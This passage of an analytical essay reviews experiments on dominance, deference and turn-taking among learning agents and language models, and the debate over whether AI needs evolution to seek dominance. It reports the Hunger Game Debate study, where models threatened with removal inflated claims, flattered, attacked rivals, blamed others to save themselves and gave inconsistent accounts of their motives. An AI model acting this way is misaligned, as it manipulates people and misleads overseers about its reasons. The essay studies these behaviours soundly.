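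The learning algorithm may matter too. Rachum and colleagues say they used only PPO to keep differences between algorithms from confusing the results. In their preliminary experiments, hierarchies became unstable at higher learning rates, with agents holding one rank for a while and then moving to another. They compare this with changes of rank in animal groups, but the causes are probably different. An animal may fall in rank because it grows old or gets hurt. In Chicken Coop, the agents' abilities don't change, and a subordinate that starts playing hawk against a committed hawk scores 8 points less than if it yields. The payoffs give a settled pair no reason to swap places, so the changes must come from the learning process, perhaps from updates large enough to overshoot.

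### Learners that do not form hierarchies

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of these results. One would be fairly easy, since the code for *Chicken Coop* is public and includes the commands for running the main experiments. Rachum and colleagues republished the same study in a Springer volume in 2025.

In a related experiment, memory alone was not enough for learners to take turns. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, had groups of two to ten Q-learners compete repeatedly for a single prize. An agent that reached it alone got 100 points. If several but not all arrived together, each got a small fixed share, and if all arrived together, they got nothing. In one version, agents could see who had won the previous episode.

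Papadopoulos and colleagues measured turn-taking with an index that is 1 when the agents rotate perfectly. They compared the trained agents with agents that moved at random, since random play also spreads the prize around to some extent:

| Agents | Trained, with memory of the last winner | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

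The trained agents did worse than random at every group size. The index rose early in training, while the agents were still trying random actions, and fell once they relied on what they had learned. A neural-network version with three agents and no memory of past winners did no better than the simpler learners.

Conventional measures would have hidden the agents' failure to take turns properly. In one such group of three, the agent with the fewest wins had 99% as many as the agent with the most. Similar totals can come from regular rotation, from long runs of wins by one agent after another, or from chance. A study of dominance that counted only total winnings could likewise mistake two agents that regularly swapped ranks for equals.

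Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the delay before cooperation is rewarded. An agent that lets another win gets nothing in that episode, and its own turn comes only several episodes later. The agents also changed their behaviour at the same time, so each was adapting to opponents whose behaviour had since changed.

Colliding carries no penalty in this game, so it isn't Chicken. An agent gets nothing by staying back and can't do worse by moving, so it has no immediate reason to yield to a determined rival. In this respect the game resembles Leimar and Bshary's simulations without damage, in which no hierarchies formed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that learning concentrated access to the prize more than chance would, but they did not report whether this produced a stable ranking. Their results therefore don't show what agents with a memory would do in Chicken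 Coop, where collisions are penalized.

Some learners do take turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe earlier work on a two-player game in which both players are rewarded if they choose different options, but one option gives a larger reward. People sometimes took turns almost perfectly, especially when each could see the other approaching an option before either had committed. In a similar game for artificial agents, learners began to alternate after researchers made them weight losses more heavily than equal gains. An older study, *How individuals learn to take turns*, proposed a learning rule for pairs of people who had to choose between two roads. Under this rule, a player may change its response to a situation if that response has recently scored below its average. Standard equations for how strategies spread had failed to reproduce the players' alternation because they predicted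 that both would keep choosing the option that was best in a single round.

Whether learners share, alternate or form a hierarchy may therefore depend on what they can observe and remember, as well as on the payoffs. No experiment has yet varied all three in the same Chicken-type game.

### Hierarchies of influence

Other researchers use "hierarchy" to mean something other than dominance. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning to push a box together. It measured how much each agent's actions depended on the states of the others and used these dependencies to infer each agent's place in the hierarchy. Because the agents shared a goal, a high position meant influence over the others, and no agent had to give up a prize.

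*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) combines influence with competition. Its agents follow simple rules for moving, finding partners, gathering food together and reproducing. Each has a number that represents its social standing. Agents with higher standing more often become the "speaker" of a group, which raises their standing further and brings them a larger return. This feedback resembles DomWorld's but begins with cooperation. In both models, the designers built the feedback into the rules, so it is not evidence that learners would discover it.

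To combine the two kinds of hierarchy, Rachum and colleagues proposed using language models as the agents and giving them a shared task while they compete for rank. They thought people might find such groups' decisions easier to understand and correct, because human groups also have to balance rivalry against common goals. They have not tested this idea, and Rachum's list of papers, as of May 2026, includes no later study of dominance. Rachum wrote in *Research update* (August 2025) that he had tried many ways to get learning agents to form groups, without success, and was moving to a different problem.

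## Deference and contests among language models

Chicken Coop's agents began with random weights and learned only from points. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Before it enters any contest, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about bosses, juniors, quarrels and compromises. If one copy of a model regularly defers to another, the deference may have developed through their contests, or the copies may be imitating people.

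### A test of deference from 1972

The most direct study so far is Barkett's (2026) master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. It adapts an experiment that the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch published in 1972. The sociologists paired Air Force enlisted personnel, put the partners in separate booths, and told them that they differed in rank. Both partners then judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, which was close to a guess. Each made a choice, learned the partner's choice, and chose again. People who believed that their partner outranked them deferred more often, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

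In Barkett's version, two language models read the same film review and rate how positive it is on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then receives its partner's status and both ratings, and gives a final rating. The models have no memory of earlier trials. A model counts as deferring if it moves its rating by more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

Barkett used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano as the stronger and GPT-3.5-turbo as the weaker, and ran about 500 trials of each combination:

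| First and second model | Their labels | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | junior, senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | equal | 76% | 78% |
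| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | none | 76% | 75% |

The first row shows the clearest result. Two copies of one model are equally good at rating reviews, so the labels "senior" and "junior" don't indicate which copy is right. Maynard Smith and Parker call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. The labels still produced a gap of 35 percentage points between the copies.

The gap depended heavily on the wording of the labels. In a pilot study where Barkett gave the models only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience, the gap was 6 points, which could easily have been chance. The larger gap appeared after Barkett called one model the "senior expert and team leader" and told the models whose judgment took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were responding more to an instruction about how to weigh the two ratings than to a social signal. This interpretation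 seems right, and it makes the result less surprising.

### Did the weaker model know it was weaker?

Barkett also concludes that differences in capability affect deference more than status does. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its status label, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to an equal copy of itself in only 44%. Barkett suggests that the weaker model treats disagreement with a more capable partner as evidence of its own error.

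The other half of the table doesn't fit this explanation. When the labels were equal or missing, the stronger model, GPT-4.1-nano, deferred as often as the weaker one. If the models had some sense of which was more capable, it should have deferred less often. It is also unclear how they could have known which was more capable, because the prompts printed in the thesis never name the partner's model and give only a single number as information about its ability.

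A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than copies of the same model. Berger and his colleagues measured how people responded to disagreements, but Barkett counts deference over all trials, including those in which the two ratings were the same and neither model could defer. Suppose a model moves towards its partner in 80% of disagreements. If two copies of GPT-4.1-nano disagreed in 55% of trials and the two different models in 97%, their deference rates would be 44% and 78%, without either model estimating the other's ability. Barkett does not report how often the first ratings differed, so this remains a guess.

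This objection does not apply to the gap between two partners, because both face the same disagreements. The labels therefore did affect behavior within pairs. The gap between the two different models was 2 points with equal labels and 41 points when the stronger model was the senior. Almost all of the increase came from the stronger model, which deferred about half as often when told it was in charge.

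When Barkett made the weaker model the senior, the gap nearly vanished, and both models deferred about 75% of the time. Barkett takes this to mean that a label cannot override real capability. But GPT-3.5-turbo hardly reacted to its label in any condition, so perhaps it was bad at following this kind of instruction. GPT-4.1-nano already deferred in 76% of trials under equal labels, so it may have had little room to defer more. These two facts would explain the result without any contest between status and capability. Pairing GPT-3.5-turbo with a copy of itself, one senior and one junior, would have helped settle this, but Barkett tested same-model pairs only with GPT-4.1-nano.

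### Deference without a contest

A model can move towards its partner's rating without submitting. Suppose two models rate a review at 0.6 and 0.8, and both change their rating to 0.7. Both count as deferring, although neither has given way to the other. The change is also sensible, since the average of two equally good, independent ratings is usually more accurate than either. Barkett's prompt encouraged this by describing the partner's judgment as worth considering.

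If the two models deferred in 76% and 78% of trials, both must have moved in at least 54%. The senior and junior copies of GPT-4.1-nano showed the one-sided pattern of a dominance relationship, in which the junior moves and the senior stays put, in between 35% and 59% of trials. The difference between the copies is real, but their relationship is much less one-sided than that of two hens when one never pecks back.

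The models also had nothing to compete for, since a senior gained nothing if its partner adopted its rating and a junior lost nothing by refusing to change its own. Every trial used fresh copies, so no model could learn from an earlier meeting or recognise a previous opponent. Barkett warns that status-seeking models could become deceptive or resist correction, but the experiment measures how models respond to the status they are assigned, not whether they seek status.

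Barkett also tested only one task and one company's models. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model from 2025 and GPT-3.5-turbo is older, so by late 2026 both were far behind the leading systems. More capable models might follow the labels more closely, or they might ignore them because a label gives no information about a film review.

### Hawk and dove for points

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and 50 people a set of 24 games, including the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players compete for a prize. The prompt tells each model to maximise its own total payoff, which gives it a reason to want the prize. In some runs the players can exchange messages before they move.

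The prize V is worth 4 and the cost of conflict C is 6, but two hawks each get V − C = −2 instead of the usual (V − C)/2 = −1. If an opponent plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk earns 4 − 6p on average and playing dove earns 2 − 2p. These are equal when p is 1/2, compared with 2/3 under the usual payoffs. Models that play hawk half the time are therefore at equilibrium, but would seem restrained to a reader who expected 2/3.

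It is hard to tell from the published scores how often each model played hawk. The main results table covers three of the six one-shot games, and Hawk–Dove isn't one of them. The behaviour score also rewards yielding. It averages four measures: how rarely the model plays hawk, how rarely both sides do, how often the model plays dove, and how efficient its payoff is. A model that always yielded to a permanent hawk would win nothing but score at least 75 out of 100, while the hawk would take the whole prize every time and score at most 50. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model plays the game well.

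Even exact rates would not show whether the models form dominance relationships, because they play this game only once. At the mixed equilibrium, two strangers end up as one hawk and one dove in half of their meetings by chance. Only a second meeting could show whether the dove had become a subordinate. The messages are more promising, because a model that announces it will play hawk, and is believed, has won before the contest starts. Between two equal players, an exchange of messages could settle who yields, as an arbitrary cue does.

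### Debating to avoid removal

Competition can also change what language models write. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude-Opus-4 discuss a task over several rounds. In an ordinary debate, the models worked on the task. For the competitive version, the researchers added to the prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

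Another language model rated every answer for puffery (inflated claims about one's own proposal), incendiary tone, aggressiveness towards opponents and flattery. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an over-competition score. They also tried adding a fair judge, a model that did not debate but commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive prompt | Competitive prompt and fair judge |
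|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Puffery accounted for most of the increase, followed by incendiary tone and then aggressiveness. The models did not get better at the task. On the persuasive essays, their factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

The models competed much more fiercely over questions with no right answer. This resembles bluffing in animal contests, since a debater can call its own proposal brilliant when nobody can look up the answer. A fair judge makes such claims less useful because it comments on the proposal itself. But a model produced the language scores by rating other models' prose, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

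The ordinary debates suggest that this behavior is not a drive for dominance, because the same models showed only a little puffery and hardly any aggression in them. The models became competitive under a prompt that announced a single winner, denied the loser any benefits and threatened the loser with removal. Ma and colleagues describe this as priming the models with a survival instinct. Because the prompt changed several things at once, the results do not show how the models would have behaved if they had been competing for points without the threat.

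In another version the models judged one another. After each round, each model named the worst proposal, and the group heard the result of the vote. As models were eliminated, the votes contained more aggression, more open wishes to win and more attempts by models to save themselves by blaming others. This version is closer to a contest because a hostile vote could remove a rival. The voting results roughly matched the models' places on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers, so the group produced a ranking of sorts, but it seems to have been based on quality. No model gave up a prize because it expected a particular opponent to fight for it.

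After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every model once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked each time why it had competed so hard. o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. Claude-Opus-4 showed the opposite pattern, blaming the rules 42% of the time after a supposed win and 2% after a supposed loss. The debates were the same in both cases, so these answers can't be reliable reports of why the models had competed as they did.

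### Copying people

Barkett's experiment had no payoffs, so they cannot explain why the junior gave way. At least two other explanations are possible. The model may have been following an instruction to give more weight to the senior's judgment, or it may have been continuing the text as people usually would, since in most human writing a trainee who disagrees with a team leader backs down.

Barkett accepts that this is a serious problem, because the models had almost certainly read about the 1972 experiment and much other research on status, and may have reproduced the findings. Barkett gives three reasons for doubting that they were merely repeating what they had read. Labels made the stronger model defer less instead of making the weaker one defer more, which one would not expect from the research on people. The responses varied from trial to trial. Capability also seemed to count for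 more than status, whereas among people status often counts for more.

None of these reasons is very strong. One would expect variation from a program that picks its words partly at random and is given a different review each time. The importance of capability may be an artefact of how often the models disagreed. The first reason counts against the idea that the models were reciting a particular experiment, but they could have learned from thousands of stories, emails and meeting transcripts that people in charge tend to stick to their opinions.

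Behaviour that responds to payoffs may also be reproduced from training data. Xie and colleagues describe one game in which Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, and both knew when it would end. Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A judge model rated the self-interest in its stated reasons at 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. This looks like a player working out its own advantage, but defecting in the last round is also a standard textbook example that was almost certainly in Kimi-K2-Thinking's training data.

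Training on human text could even hide a tendency towards dominance that competition would otherwise produce, because people write a lot about fairness and taking turns as well as about rank. If two language models took turns in a Hawk–Dove game, that would not show that payoffs favour turn-taking over dominance. Likewise, a junior agent's submission does not show that payoffs favour dominance.

### Separating the explanations

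No study appears to have tested whether language models settle into stable ranks when they play Hawk–Dove repeatedly against opponents they can recognise. Such a study would be fairly cheap to run and could be designed to distinguish copying from responding to payoffs.

Suppose six copies of one model meet in random pairs, as in Chicken Coop. Each copy has a meaningless name, and before every meeting it sees the results of its earlier meetings with the same opponent. The two moves also have meaningless names, so nothing in the prompt mentions fighting or yielding. The prompt should vary the order in which it lists the players, since otherwise the copies could settle on the convention that the first player listed takes the prize.

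Two copies of a language model with identical prompts and no randomness would always make the same move, so they could never form a dominance relationship. But language models normally choose their words with some randomness. If each copy plays hawk 40% of the time, the two make different moves in 48% of their meetings, so their moves should first differ after about two meetings on average. From then on, each copy has a different record, which it can use as a cue for who yields next time.

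The important step is to change the payoffs. With V = 4 and C = 10, an equal opponent does best to yield to a committed hawk. With V = 4 and C = 2, fighting back earns 1 point on average, and yielding still earns nothing. Two equal players might then fight, or learn to share, but neither has any reason to accept a permanently lower place. Some groups would also get the labels "senior" and "junior", with no instruction about what the labels mean. The two explanations then predict different results:

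| Cost of losing | Labels | If payoffs decide | If models copy human deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | One of each pair yields, or they take turns | No steady subordinate |
| 10 | senior, junior | One yields, probably the junior | The junior yields |
| 2 | none | They fight or share | No steady subordinate |
| 2 | senior, junior | They fight or share | The junior yields |

The second row can't separate the explanations, because players who care only about points could still use a familiar label to decide who yields. The last row is the most useful. A junior that kept yielding there would give up a point per meeting, and its own record would make that fairly obvious, so the habit must have come from somewhere other than the game. Barkett's pilot suggests that bare labels may do very little, in which case players in this row would fight or share, and the first row would become the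 most useful. Another set of groups could receive an explicit instruction to respect seniority, to measure how much of the effect is obedience.

The same set-up could help answer the question about linearity that Chicken Coop left open, because researchers can control exactly what a language model remembers. If each copy is given only its record against the current opponent, which copy defers in one pair should be almost independent of the other pairs, and linear hierarchies should be about as rare as if a coin toss had decided each pair. If each copy is also given its record against everyone else, a run of wins might make it less likely to defer to the next opponent. A sharp rise in linear hierarchies would then suggest winner and loser effects.

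Changing the payoffs does not fully remove the confound. A capable model may recognise a disguised Hawk–Dove game and play as a game theorist would recommend. It would then be responding to the payoffs, but with a strategy learned from people. Barkett proposes training models on text with the social psychology removed. That would remove the 1972 experiment but leave the stories and emails, and removing every trace of deference from human writing is probably impossible.

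A more practical option is to train the models further on the game. A researcher could start with copies that show no stable ranks, reward some groups with points under C = 10 and others under C = 2, and compare them afterwards. All the copies would have been trained on the same text, so if lasting subordinates appeared only in the C = 10 groups, where losing took away more points, the difference would have to come from the payoffs.

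## Does dominance come from competition or from biology?

If language models formed ranks only when losing took away more points, that would show that payoffs can make one agent yield to another, but not that any agent valued rank for its own sake. Several well-known scientists think artificial agents have no reason to value rank, because they did not evolve.

### Horns and intelligence

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, so a more intelligent system is better at reaching its goals but need not have different ones. Pinker thinks that people who expect intelligent machines to depose their makers "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes history's despots to natural selection acting on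 the brains of one species of primate.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Horns can help an animal survive without giving it a drive to dominate, and they think the same is true of intelligence. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. Artificial systems did not go through natural selection, so their designers can combine intelligence with whatever goal they choose.

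These are good reasons to think that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive for dominance. But artificial agents might still acquire one from something other than natural selection. Pinker came close to this point in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he traced the human goal of dominating rivals to natural selection, "an inherently competitive process". If competition made our ancestors domineering, training artificial agents to compete with one another might have a similar effect.

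LeCun and Zador take their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close-knit groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and males sometimes fight over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

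The elephants are evidence against intelligence as the cause, since the two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent. But they don't show whether testosterone or competition is responsible, because the males are also the ones competing for a prize that only a few can have. The hormonal explanation seems too simple for hens, since Schjelderup-Ebbe's despots were female, and he recorded their pecking at feeding time. In an experiment cited by Leimar and Bshary, testosterone made female cleaner fish more aggressive, so it may be part of how evolution prepares animals for contests, but it would not explain why there is anything to fight over.

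The female elephants also show that intelligent social animals can evolve without forming a clear hierarchy, so evolution doesn't guarantee one.

### A drive to submit

LeCun has since said, in posts quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, that evolution gave people drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Crest Africa reports that he also wants AI systems to have built-in objectives such as submission to humans and empathy, which he compares to animal instincts.

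This goes further than the 2019 article. Machines would not need a drive to submit if they had no drive for dominance and could not come to dominate people without one. Adding a drive to submit makes sense if a machine with no interest in rank might still come into conflict with people. But it would not settle contests between machines. Two assistants that submit to every human could still compete for the last seat on a flight on behalf of different travellers.

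Pinker still defends his earlier view in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch published by Joseph Walker. Pinker asks why a powerful computer would mind being a slave if nobody had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch answers that a truly creative system must be able to change its values, and that creativity and obedience are incompatible. He expects such systems to be people with rights, and thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible way they could cause a disaster.

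Pinker would prefer AI to be built "as tools rather than as agents or rivals". Following this advice would prevent dominance hierarchies even if he is wrong about where drives come from, because tools without rivals would not compete in contests.

### The objection from competition

LeCun's critics often reply that an agent can seek power without an instinct for it. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans, humans ... will still*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents with different goals come into conflict whatever their instincts. One commenter points out that people poison ants in their homes without any instinct to do so, and another calls dominance "the result, not the cause of behavior". A separate argument, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, does not depend on whether competing agents form ranks.

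The experiments with simple learners suggest a different objection. Nobody seems to have published it in this form as a reply to Pinker or LeCun, but it follows naturally from the results:

1. Agents with no evolutionary history form dominance hierarchies when they compete for points.
2. Their payoffs explain why one member of each pair yields, and recognition explains how an agent can yield to one opponent and prevail over another.
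3. Neither the payoffs nor recognition requires evolution.
4. Dominance therefore does not require biology.

Rachum and colleagues provide the evidence for the first step, but for a different purpose. They hope dominance hierarchies will help groups of artificial agents coordinate and fit in better with human institutions.

The argument works if "dominance" means a pattern of contest outcomes. But Pinker and LeCun are writing about a drive. Chicken Coop's agents got no points for rank, so their behaviour doesn't show that unevolved agents develop a drive for it.

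The objection still matters because the evolutionary view may reassure people more than it should. A reader who learns that machines lack a drive for dominance might conclude that no machine will become dominant. In Chicken Coop's linear hierarchies, the top agent has no such drive, yet it takes the prize from all five others.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases. "No" under prize or costly fights means that it plays no part in how the agents behave.

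| Case | Contested prize | Costly fights | Unequal ability | Recognition | Memory | Learning | Selection | Lasting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens in a flock | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hall and colleagues, harmful fights | yes | yes | yes | only one opponent | yes | in some runs | tests of stability | yes, in pairs |
| Van Doorn and colleagues, pairs | yes | yes | no | only one opponent | latest result | no | yes | in some equilibria |
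| DomWorld | no | no | created by fights | no | only as strength | no | no | yes |
| Perkes and Laskowski, different sizes | no | no | yes | no | own results | yes | no | yes |
| Perkes and Laskowski, equal sizes | no | no | no | no | own results | yes | no | no |
| Leimar and Bshary | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leimar and Bshary, harmless fights | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
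| Chicken Coop | yes | yes | no | yes | only in the network | yes | no | yes |
| Chicken Coop, random opponent numbers | yes | yes | no | no | only in the network | yes | no | much less clear |
| Ding and colleagues' grid | yes | yes | no | no | last round | yes | no | two roles, no ranks |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | yes | no | no | last winner, in one version | last winner, in one version | yes | no | not reported |
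| Barkett, two copies of a model | no | no | no | status label | no | only from text | no | some deference |

Hierarchies can form without selection, as they did in Chicken Coop, in DomWorld and in the simulation by Perkes and Laskowski. They can also form without learning, since neither DomWorld's agents nor the animals modelled by Van Doorn and colleagues learn. But if agents start out equal, something has to turn a chance result into a lasting difference, whether learning, an evolved rule or a rule that a programmer wrote.

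Recognition of opponents and unequal ability can partly replace each other. If some animals are stronger, a weak one can learn to give up early without knowing which opponent it faces. Chicken Coop's equally able agents need recognition to form a full ranking, but DomWorld's agents come to differ in strength and can form a ranking without it. Rachum and colleagues cite Tomlinson's proposal that agents must perceive their opponents before social relationships can form between them. That seems right for identical agents, but too strong as a general rule if a stable ranking counts as a social relationship.

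Three of the cases with a lasting order or some deference have no contested prize, and in each the researchers supplied a rule or an instruction instead. DomWorld's agents attack whoever comes too close, the animals of different sizes set their effort by a formula, and Barkett told the models whose judgment took precedence. In every case where agents could choose between fighting and yielding and settled into ranks, they had both something to win and something to lose. The two rows for Leimar and Bshary give the clearest evidence that harm matters.

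### When competition is enough

Competition for a prize is therefore not enough. Rachum and colleagues state the condition precisely. They look for a game with exactly two stable equilibria, each of which is better for a different player. In Chicken this holds when

T > R > S > P

T is the payoff for taking the prize from a dove, R is the payoff to each dove when two doves meet, S is the payoff for yielding to a hawk, and P is the payoff for a fight. In Chicken Coop, T is 5, R is 0, S is −2 and P is −10.

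If a fight gave each agent −1 instead of −10, yielding would be worse than fighting, and both agents would do best to always play hawk. If two doves got 6 each instead of 0, taking the prize would be worse than sharing, and both would do best to play dove. Either change to the payoffs would prevent dominance relationships from forming, although the learners would be the same and would still have no ancestors.

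Some agents could also avoid fights without dominance, by sharing or taking turns. The experiments therefore support the claim that competition can produce dominance, but not that it usually will.

### Who supplied the competition?

A defender of the evolutionary view could reply that Rachum and colleagues supplied the competition themselves when they chose the game. Hens compete without anyone arranging it, because they need food and food is limited. The agents in Chicken Coop may form hierarchies only because the game copies this part of biology.

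This is a fair description of Chicken Coop, but it weakens much of the objection. If scarcity is the part of biology that matters, machines can face it without having evolved. Agents that people put to work may also need the same resources as other agents.

Suppose two companies' purchasing programs bid for the same computing time every night. Only one can have it, and a bidding war costs both companies more than the time is worth. The programs can identify each other and adjust their bids based on past results. One program might learn to drop out whenever the other appears, and the other to bid high every time. An observer would see a dominance relationship, although both companies rewarded their programs only for saving money.

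The seller could prevent this with a small change, such as allotting the time by lottery or dividing it. Two self-driving cars that reach a junction together are also in a contest where colliding is far worse than waiting. But they may never meet again, and traffic rules already determine which should go first, so they have no reason to develop a relationship of their own.

These hypothetical examples show what to look for in a real system: whether agents can divide what they compete for, how much a clash harms them, and whether the same agents meet again and can adapt to each other.

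### What happens if agents share the reward

Designers can also remove the conflict of interest by giving both agents in a pair the same reward. Suppose each Chicken Coop agent received the average of the two scores. Two hawks would still get −10 each and two doves 0, but a hawk and a dove would now get 1.5 each. If the opponent plays hawk with probability y, hawk is then better than dove by

1.5 − 13y

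With separate rewards, the figure was 5 − 13y. The coefficient 13 makes a small difference between two learners grow, and it stays the same, so two agents would still split into a hawk and a dove.

The split would be a division of labour, though, because neither agent would lose anything by playing dove. Rachum and colleagues' measure of rapport would still be high, since it depends only on how often each agent plays hawk, but their requirement that each agent do better in a different equilibrium would exclude this case. A researcher who recorded only who yields to whom could mistake cooperation for dominance.

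Two doves in Chicken Coop also waste part of the prize. If they received 1.5 each as well, playing hawk would earn 11.5y less than playing dove. Hawk could then never earn more, and the agents would have no need for separate roles.

### Habits, plans and drives

An agent that has learned to yield to one opponent has a habit. It does not follow that the agent dislikes a low rank, or that the agent it yields to likes a high one. To see what a drive would add, suppose every Chicken Coop agent got a bonus of a points each time it played hawk, whatever the opponent did. Hawk would then be better than dove by

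5 + a − 13y

Without the aggression bonus, an agent should yield once its opponent plays hawk more than 38% of the time. With a bonus of 4, that threshold rises to 69%. With a bonus above 8, the agent should fight even an opponent that always plays hawk. If all six agents had a bonus that large, they would fight in every meeting, and no hierarchy could form.

A taste for rank would be harder to detect. Suppose an agent got a bonus only when it played hawk and its opponent yielded. However large the bonus, the agent would gain nothing by fighting an opponent that never yields. Agents with this bonus could therefore settle into the same kind of hierarchy as agents without it, and an observer could not tell from a record of their contests which group valued rank.

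Researchers could find out by making rank worthless. They could remove the prize, charge 1 point for every hawk move and let the agents continue learning. Agents that had learned only from points should stop playing hawk. If agents with a bonus of 3 for making others yield had opponents that still yielded, they would gain 2 points each time they played hawk and should continue. (The agents need time to relearn, because an old habit could otherwise pass for a drive.)

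An agent might also seek rank as part of a plan. Rachum and colleagues suggest using algorithms such as LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its opponents learn. They think this might encourage what they call second-order dominance-seeking, in which an agent acts to make another agent rank it higher.

A Chicken Coop subordinate that fights back scores 8 points less at each meeting than it would by yielding. If the dominant agent eventually learned to yield, the former subordinate would get 5 points at each meeting, 7 more than before. Two agents meet about 100 times between updates, so the subordinate would lose about 800 points by fighting until the next update. If that update made the dominant agent yield, which is optimistic, the former subordinate would recover its losses after about 115 more meetings.

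Such an agent could look ambitious, since it would accept heavy losses for a higher rank. But with only 50 meetings left, it would have no reason to rebel, because it could not earn back the points it lost. An agent that valued rank for its own sake might rebel anyway.

### Selection on artificial agents

The simulations in which animals evolved to value aggression suggest that selection can give animals that learn a drive for it. Selection can also make them more aggressive without changing what they value. McNamara and colleagues modelled both possibilities. In one version, animals inherited a starting tendency towards one action and learned from accurate rewards.

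When these animals could search for food or scrounge it, the starting bias evolved to about −2.7. If the logistic rule in Leimar's models applies, this bias means the animals began by scrounging about 94% of the time, even though they did not overvalue scrounged food. An animal born with a strong tendency to play hawk could also seem to enjoy fighting when it didn't, so even inherited aggression is not always evidence of a drive.

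McNamara and colleagues predict that consistent differences between group members are partly inherited and partly learned, and that the inherited part evolves because other members are learning. If this is right, competition shapes both what animals inherit and what they learn, so competition and biology are not rival explanations of dominance in animals.

The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems too, and give them instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and acquiring resources. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*. They think domestication is a better comparison, because people decide which systems to keep and copy.

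In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, from the narrow targets that people give to machines. A moth whose wings deceive predators is more likely to leave offspring. Boudry argues that a language model in use gains no such advantage by deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. But he accepts that selection in the wild could produce systems with drives of their own after millions of rounds of reproduction, and supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves.

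Boudry's opponents in this debate are Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete central human control. Boudry is much less worried than they are about the present, but both sides see uncontrolled reproduction as dangerous.

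But human control may not rule out a drive for dominance. People have bred gamecocks to fight, and a developer could do something similar by accident, for example by training six agents against one another, copying only the highest scorer and repeating this many times. An agent could then get copied by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. Leimar and Bshary found that local competition of this kind led their simulated animals to value aggression more. It could do the same in artificial agents if the copies varied in how much they valued aggression.

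### What each side can keep

The experiments don't contradict the claim by Pinker, LeCun and Zador that intelligence does not bring a drive for dominance with it. None of them found such a drive in agents that had neither inherited one nor received it from a designer. But the fact that a machine did not evolve is not enough reason to expect it to lack the drive. A drive for dominance needs something that rewards aggression or rank for its own sake, or favours agents that value them, and natural selection is only one process that can do this. A programmer could also add points for winning, or keep copying the agents that treat their rivals worst. Language models are a harder case because they learn from the writing of people, who did evolve, and may imitate human behaviour.

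The objectors are right that a dominance hierarchy does not need biology. Chicken Coop shows this, even though its designers chose the game. To predict a hierarchy elsewhere, the objectors would have to show that agents do better by taking the prize than by sharing it, and better by yielding than by fighting a determined opponent. They would also have to explain why the agents don't take turns. If a hierarchy did form, it would not show that the agent at the top wanted to be there.
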